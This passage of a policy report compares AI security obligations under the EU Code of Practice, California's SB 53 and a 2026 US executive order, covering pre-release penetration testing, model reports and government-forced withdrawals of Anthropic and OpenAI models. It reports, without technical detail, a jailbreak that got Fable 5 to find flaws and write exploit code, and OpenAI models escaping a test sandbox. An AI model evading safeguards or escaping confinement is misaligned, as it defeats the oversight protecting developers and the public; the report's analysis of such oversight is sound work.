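- frequent red teaming of network and physical access
- bug bounties for systems that the public can reach
- periodic tests of employees' integrity
- a secure channel through which outsiders can report flaws
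- software that detects intruders, and a team to respond to its alerts.

Samwald and colleagues do not use the term "penetration test". Frequent red teaming, which here means attacks on the organisation's defences, could include penetration tests, but the developer's own staff could do all of it. The condition on outside reviews allows a company with a large security team to decide that it doesn't need any. Such a company probably has the skill to find its own security flaws, but it would miss the fresh view of an outside team.

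The Code is stricter about tests of a model's behaviour. Signatories must have independent evaluators test for systemic risks before release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate length for most such tests but sets no length for a security review.

A reporting channel helps only if somebody acts on the reports. SGLang's maintainers had not acted on Antiproof's findings when they became public. The Code requires a timely response to malicious activity on the developer's own networks, but it sets no deadline for fixing a flaw that an outsider reports.

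The words "as appropriate" in several of these measures leave signatories less freedom than they may seem to. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk, through best practice or something better, and it defines best practice as what developers accept as the best available method. If most large developers hired outside penetration testers before each release, the AI Office could argue that a signatory who didn't was falling short.

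### What must happen before release

No measure in Appendix 4 has its own deadline tied to a release. Signatories can introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so a developer could launch while an outside review was still under way.

Before it places a model on the market, a signatory to the Code must complete a full assessment of systemic risks, including those from theft and unauthorised access, and decide that they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back or restrict the model, reduce the risks and assess them again. The signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" in a framework that it must finish at least two weeks before the release. It must also find the risks acceptable to continue developing a model, so the rule can protect the weights before launch.

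The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The security part must contain:

- the Security Goal
- every security measure in place, and how they together meet the goal
- how far they match outside guidance, such as RAND's report on securing model weights
- a justification for each listed measure that the developer replaced with another
- any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

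The report must also describe the limitations of safeguards against misuse, but the Code of Practice does not require this for security measures. A developer could apparently describe its patching process in detail without mentioning that a serious flaw was still unpatched on launch day, unless an outside review mentioned it or the flaw affected the argument that the risks were acceptable.

The office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its approval. If the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the list of security measures or the outside reviews. The office therefore might not see the main security evidence until three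 weeks after customers start using the model.

The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. A bank choosing between two suppliers can't count on finding either one's test results.

The Code gives some outside testers more freedom to publish. After release, signatories must offer independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. Signatories can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. By contrast, OpenAI's contracts with private testers require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. But the evaluators study the model's risks, and the Code doesn't guarantee them access to the serving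 software.

### California's law: a framework the developer must follow

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties.

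Section 22757.12 of the *California Business and Professions Code* requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the topics in the law include protecting unreleased weights from theft or alteration, using third parties to assess risks, and reviewing whether safeguards are adequate before deciding to deploy a model. A developer must describe its approach to each topic, so it could apparently comply with the third-party provision by stating that it seldom hires outside testers.

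The law requires large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. Under section 22757.15 of the *California Business and Professions Code*, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If a large developer voluntarily promised in its framework to run a test before every release, it would therefore be legally required to do so.

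This gives developers an incentive to promise less. A developer that promises only "appropriate testing" can hardly break its commitment, whereas anyone could prove a breach of a promise to get an outside test before every release and fix all critical flaws. The maximum penalties are also small for companies of this size. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover would face at most $300 million in the EU and $1 million for a single violation in California. It may worry more about bad publicity than about either penalty.

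California's law is also weaker than the EU Code on reporting thefts. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. But CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the definition of such an incident mostly requires deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. If a thief copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer might never have to tell the state. The EU Code normally gives signatories five days to report a serious breach of this kind.

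An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits of the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that SB 53 left the audits out. After the break-ins of 2026, Newsom changed course, and in September he signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' entry criteria and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register.

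On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that go further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the standards would cover security and that state officials might choose which auditor tests which company. Having the state choose would address a problem that Rif Saurous of METR described at a state hearing, where he said auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers to keep getting work. The proposals still need legislation, and lawmakers return on 7 December.

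### One framework for two laws

A developer covered by both laws can address both in one document. METR (2025) published a template that marks which clauses come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, which it used to rate Astra.

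OpenAI's section on security follows the Code's structure closely, with entries for unreleased weights, interfaces, insiders and assurance. OpenAI encrypts the weights, requires several people to approve access, and limits how fast data can move through the interfaces. It checks these controls through "internal and external assessments", including red teaming, penetration tests, vulnerability scans, and audits of whether the controls operated as described over a period of time.

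These are sensible methods, but the list contains no results. OpenAI doesn't give the scope or frequency of the penetration tests, who does them, or what finding would delay a launch. It also doesn't describe the attackers that its protections should stop, as the Code requires a Security Goal to do. OpenAI may have included these details in the full version that it must give the AI Office. It could still publish the number of tests a year and the share of serious findings that it fixed within a month.

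The document also shows how a developer can keep a promise and still have a security failure. OpenAI states that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that they can't freely send data out. The sandbox its models escaped from in July would have fitted that description, because it had no direct internet connection. A promise to have outsiders attack each sandbox before a new model uses it would have been easier to check, and the testing would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

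OpenAI is firmer about the risks of the models themselves, and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. It assesses that risk mainly through the model's capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, and does not mention penetration testing as a condition of release.

Cohere and Anthropic have made different promises.

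| Developer | Security tests promised | Link to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Independent penetration test of containers and models | Before each significant release, with flaws patched or mitigated first |
| OpenAI | Penetration tests, red teaming, scans and audits, some of them external | None stated |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Independent audits and periodic expert red teaming of the whole organisation | Protection at this level was a condition of release until February 2026, but a fresh test was not |

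Of the three frameworks, only Cohere's ties an outside penetration test to each significant release. Anthropic's tests are broader. A developer that used both kinds of test would have evidence about the security of the container and of the company that stores the model.

The table covers only what companies promise, and they may test far more. OpenAI may well commission an outside penetration test before every launch, but under California's law it would face no penalty for skipping one. A large developer that copied Cohere's wording into its framework would be penalized for skipping the test.

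### Flaws in containers that customers run

The Code's security provisions are mainly about preventing the theft of weights. Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. Many of the flaws that testers found in 2025 and 2026 harmed users in other ways.

| Flaw | What an attacker could gain | Does Commitment 6 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
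| SGLang's unprotected copy of the weights | The model | Yes, on the developer's own servers |
| Escape through NVIDIA's toolkit | Control of the host, perhaps including the weights | Yes, if it exposes unreleased weights |
| vLLM's contaminated answers | Corruption of another customer's answers | Not clearly |
| The ChatGPT Agent exploit chain | The user's logged-in accounts | Not clearly |
| Cohere's Terrarium sandbox | A customer's secrets and databases | Probably not |

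The Code is especially hard to apply to containers that run on customers' machines. If the weights inside are secret, the developer should in principle register every copy and receive an alert when someone moves one. But Cohere promises private customers that it will have no access to their computers. Cohere could require customers by contract to keep such records, or propose an alternative measure to the AI Office. The duty to apply updates and patches seems to concern the signatory's own systems, and nothing in Appendix 4 requires the signatory to send customers a corrected container.

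Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights, so it does not protect anyone who runs Cohere's Command A+ on a faulty inference engine.

The drafters have a good defence. Article 55 concerns risks to society from the most capable models, and a break-in at one bank is serious but rarely systemic. Other EU laws, including those on personal data, apply to the bank and its suppliers. Requiring every developer to guarantee the security of software on machines it can't see would also discourage private deployment, which many customers choose for security.

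Still, a flaw in a widely used container can affect thousands of organisations at once, and a customer's server may be the easiest place to steal a secret model. California's law doesn't close the gap either, because its cybersecurity provision is also about protecting unreleased weights. For now, customers depend on their contracts and on promises such as Cohere's.

Samwald and colleagues state that a risk assessment should consider the system around a model, including other software and the computers that run it, where foreseeable. The AI Office could therefore, without new rules, ask a signatory that ships secret weights in containers for the results of the last outside test and the time customers took to install the fixes.

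## United States, 2026: government testing before release

California and the EU leave developers to run or commission most security tests themselves. In June 2026 the US federal government set up a way to test the most capable models itself before release. Participation was voluntary, but within a month officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another.

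### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, and that Trump rejected it hours before the signing ceremony. According to Lawfare, phone calls from technology leaders reportedly derailed the ceremony, and the loudest public objection was that the draft would slow US developers in the race with China. Trump signed the final version twelve days later, which gives the government up to 30 days.

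Trump gave the agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to design the framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early.

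The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, not to the public. If partners get the model a month before the public does, government testing could start two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

The order refers only to "access" to the model, with protection for the developer's secrets. It doesn't mention weights, source code or containers. Anthropic has offered designated government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, help from its staff, and computing power.

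#### Misuse of a model and flaws in its server

The NSA's benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's systems, not whether an outsider could break into the developer's systems. A model with modest hacking skills might still run on an SGLang server that lets strangers copy its weights. Trump's instructions on frontier models don't call for tests of the inference engine, the container or the storage. Their cybersecurity requirements apply to the government's access to the model, so they protect it from leaks during the test.

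In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. If it works, maintainers should receive fewer duplicate reports. The clearinghouse would help model developers most if its members scanned the software that serves models, such as vLLM.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

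On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before giving them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

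That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It later identified the trigger as a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, and Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement.

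This finding was about misuse, not a flaw in the servers that ran Fable, and it was probably minor. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

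Officials were also concerned that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use the models, according to the America First Policy Institute, which quotes them and supports the controls. This concern explains the choice of export controls better than Amazon's report does. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic doesn't describe these discussions in its statements.

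#### What changed before access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, which Anthropic passes to an older model. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong, though no one else has reported this opinion. If they did, it is hard to see why the original bypass justified a recall. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order.

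In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The answer matters to other developers because they could copy a classifier more easily than a private agreement.

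Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's narrower bypass still caused a recall, partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. It might score high on the third, low effort, because Anthropic understood the technique to consist essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

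A weakness of the first criterion is that the same jailbreak will score lower as other models improve, even if it is as harmful as before. The companies drafting the scale would benefit from low scores, so it would be more credible if an independent body maintained it, as FIRST does for CVSS.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's science policy office and its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked a US developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had planned a general release, but on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies instead.

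OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) does not cite any finding as the reason for the request. OpenAI had tested whether Sol, the strongest of the three versions, could attack the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical. The company had also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

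Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* relays an Axios report that the Commerce Department approved the wider release after further government testing. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Officials did not say publicly what the tests found, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI changed anything because of them.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
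|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Export licence requirement three days after launch | Request to limit the launch |
| Finding made public | Amazon's bypass of Fable's safeguards | None |
| Before wider access | New classifier, tests by CAISI, promises to the government | More government tests |
| Still undisclosed | Which of these satisfied Commerce | What prompted the request and what the tests found |

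OpenAI's models escaped their test sandbox the day before this launch, but the company didn't link them to the Hugging Face break-in until later that month, so the government is very unlikely to have considered the break-in when it approved the release. The government's request concerned what customers might do with GPT-5.6, not the systems where OpenAI tested its models. A penetration test of those systems would have been much more likely to find the way out of the sandbox than any benchmark of Sol's abilities.

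### A voluntary check or a licence

Supporters of the June order see it as a way to examine serious risks before customers or criminals have the model. One contributor to a Council on Foreign Relations discussion calls it an important first step, though another, Vinh Nguyen, warns that defining a covered model will be difficult. The government knows things about foreign hackers that developers don't, and trusted partners can repair their software before attackers get a similar tool. There is also some reason to keep the NSA's benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and the score would no longer measure much.

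Critics answer that a company can't freely refuse an invitation from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article. He sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. The administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it, though no statute gives it this power. It could delay one company and approve its competitor without outsiders ever learning why.

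Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but some on the right agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as involuntary preapproval, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of de facto licensing.

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. But this disclaimer covers only that section, and ten days after the order, Commerce used export controls to require Anthropic to obtain a licence. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer probably couldn't sue based on the disclaimer.

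Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls on Anthropic and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The critics are right that in June two companies needed official approval before they could sell a model widely, with no published criteria or appeal process. Their claim that OpenAI acted out of fear is less certain, since the company described the preview as the strongest path to a broad release. Both decisions came before the framework was ready, so officials may have written clearer rules since.

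Both companies accept some government control. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but opposes making it the long-term default. Conner also accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress.

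The government could meet these demands without revealing the questions in its classified benchmark, by publishing who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can challenge it. The EU's AI Office can also restrict a model, but under a published law.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House briefed selected companies on 4 August and planned to show the details only to participants. Semafor reports an objection from industry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

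Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, participants and legal basis. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

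Since the November elections, the administration has turned to the companies' own controls. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed an AI accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. By the same date, each is to announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer's incidents. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for these controls.

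These commitments cover some of what the June order left out, since auditors might examine the sandboxes that confine a model under test. But the companies hire the auditors, and the milestones don't include publishing the auditors' findings or the framework.

### What testers can do in 30 days

A month is a long time by private testers' standards. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, some testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to it, with capped usage. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes these problems to testers' reliance on goodwill, because companies give access voluntarily.

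However, a month is short for a test that includes repairs, since thirty days contain about 21 working days. The table divides those days among the stages of a penetration test, using invented but plausible figures.

| Stage | Working days |
|---|---|
| Agree the scope and set up access | 3 |
| Discovery | 4 |
| Attack | 7 |
| Report and triage | 2 |
| Repair | 3 |
| Retest | 2 |

On this schedule, the testers spend only a third of the window attacking. If the repair takes two weeks instead of three days, the retest falls after the release to partners. Fable's new classifier was ready 18 days after the Commerce letter, a period that included negotiations and CAISI's tests. A repair that took 18 days would fit into the window only if the testers reported the problem by day 12.

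The government's civilian testers also have little money. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has lost staff, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicise the findings, while others hope it will bring more funding.

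Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a hard hacking benchmark needs unpublished flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on the exploit market. At those prices, forty would cost $2–4 million, or 20–40% of CAISI's yearly budget. The NSA is far larger and may not need to buy them, which is a good reason to put it in charge of the benchmark, even though the public will see less of the results.

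Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a misaligned model could do harm in a company's internal tests before any customer has it. The June order could allow this, since a developer can ask the government about a model still under development. Government testers could examine a developer's serving engine and container even earlier, before the new weights exist, since Zhao and colleagues found flaws in the engines vLLM and SGLang with a very small model. The testers could then use the 30 days for the model and its safeguards.
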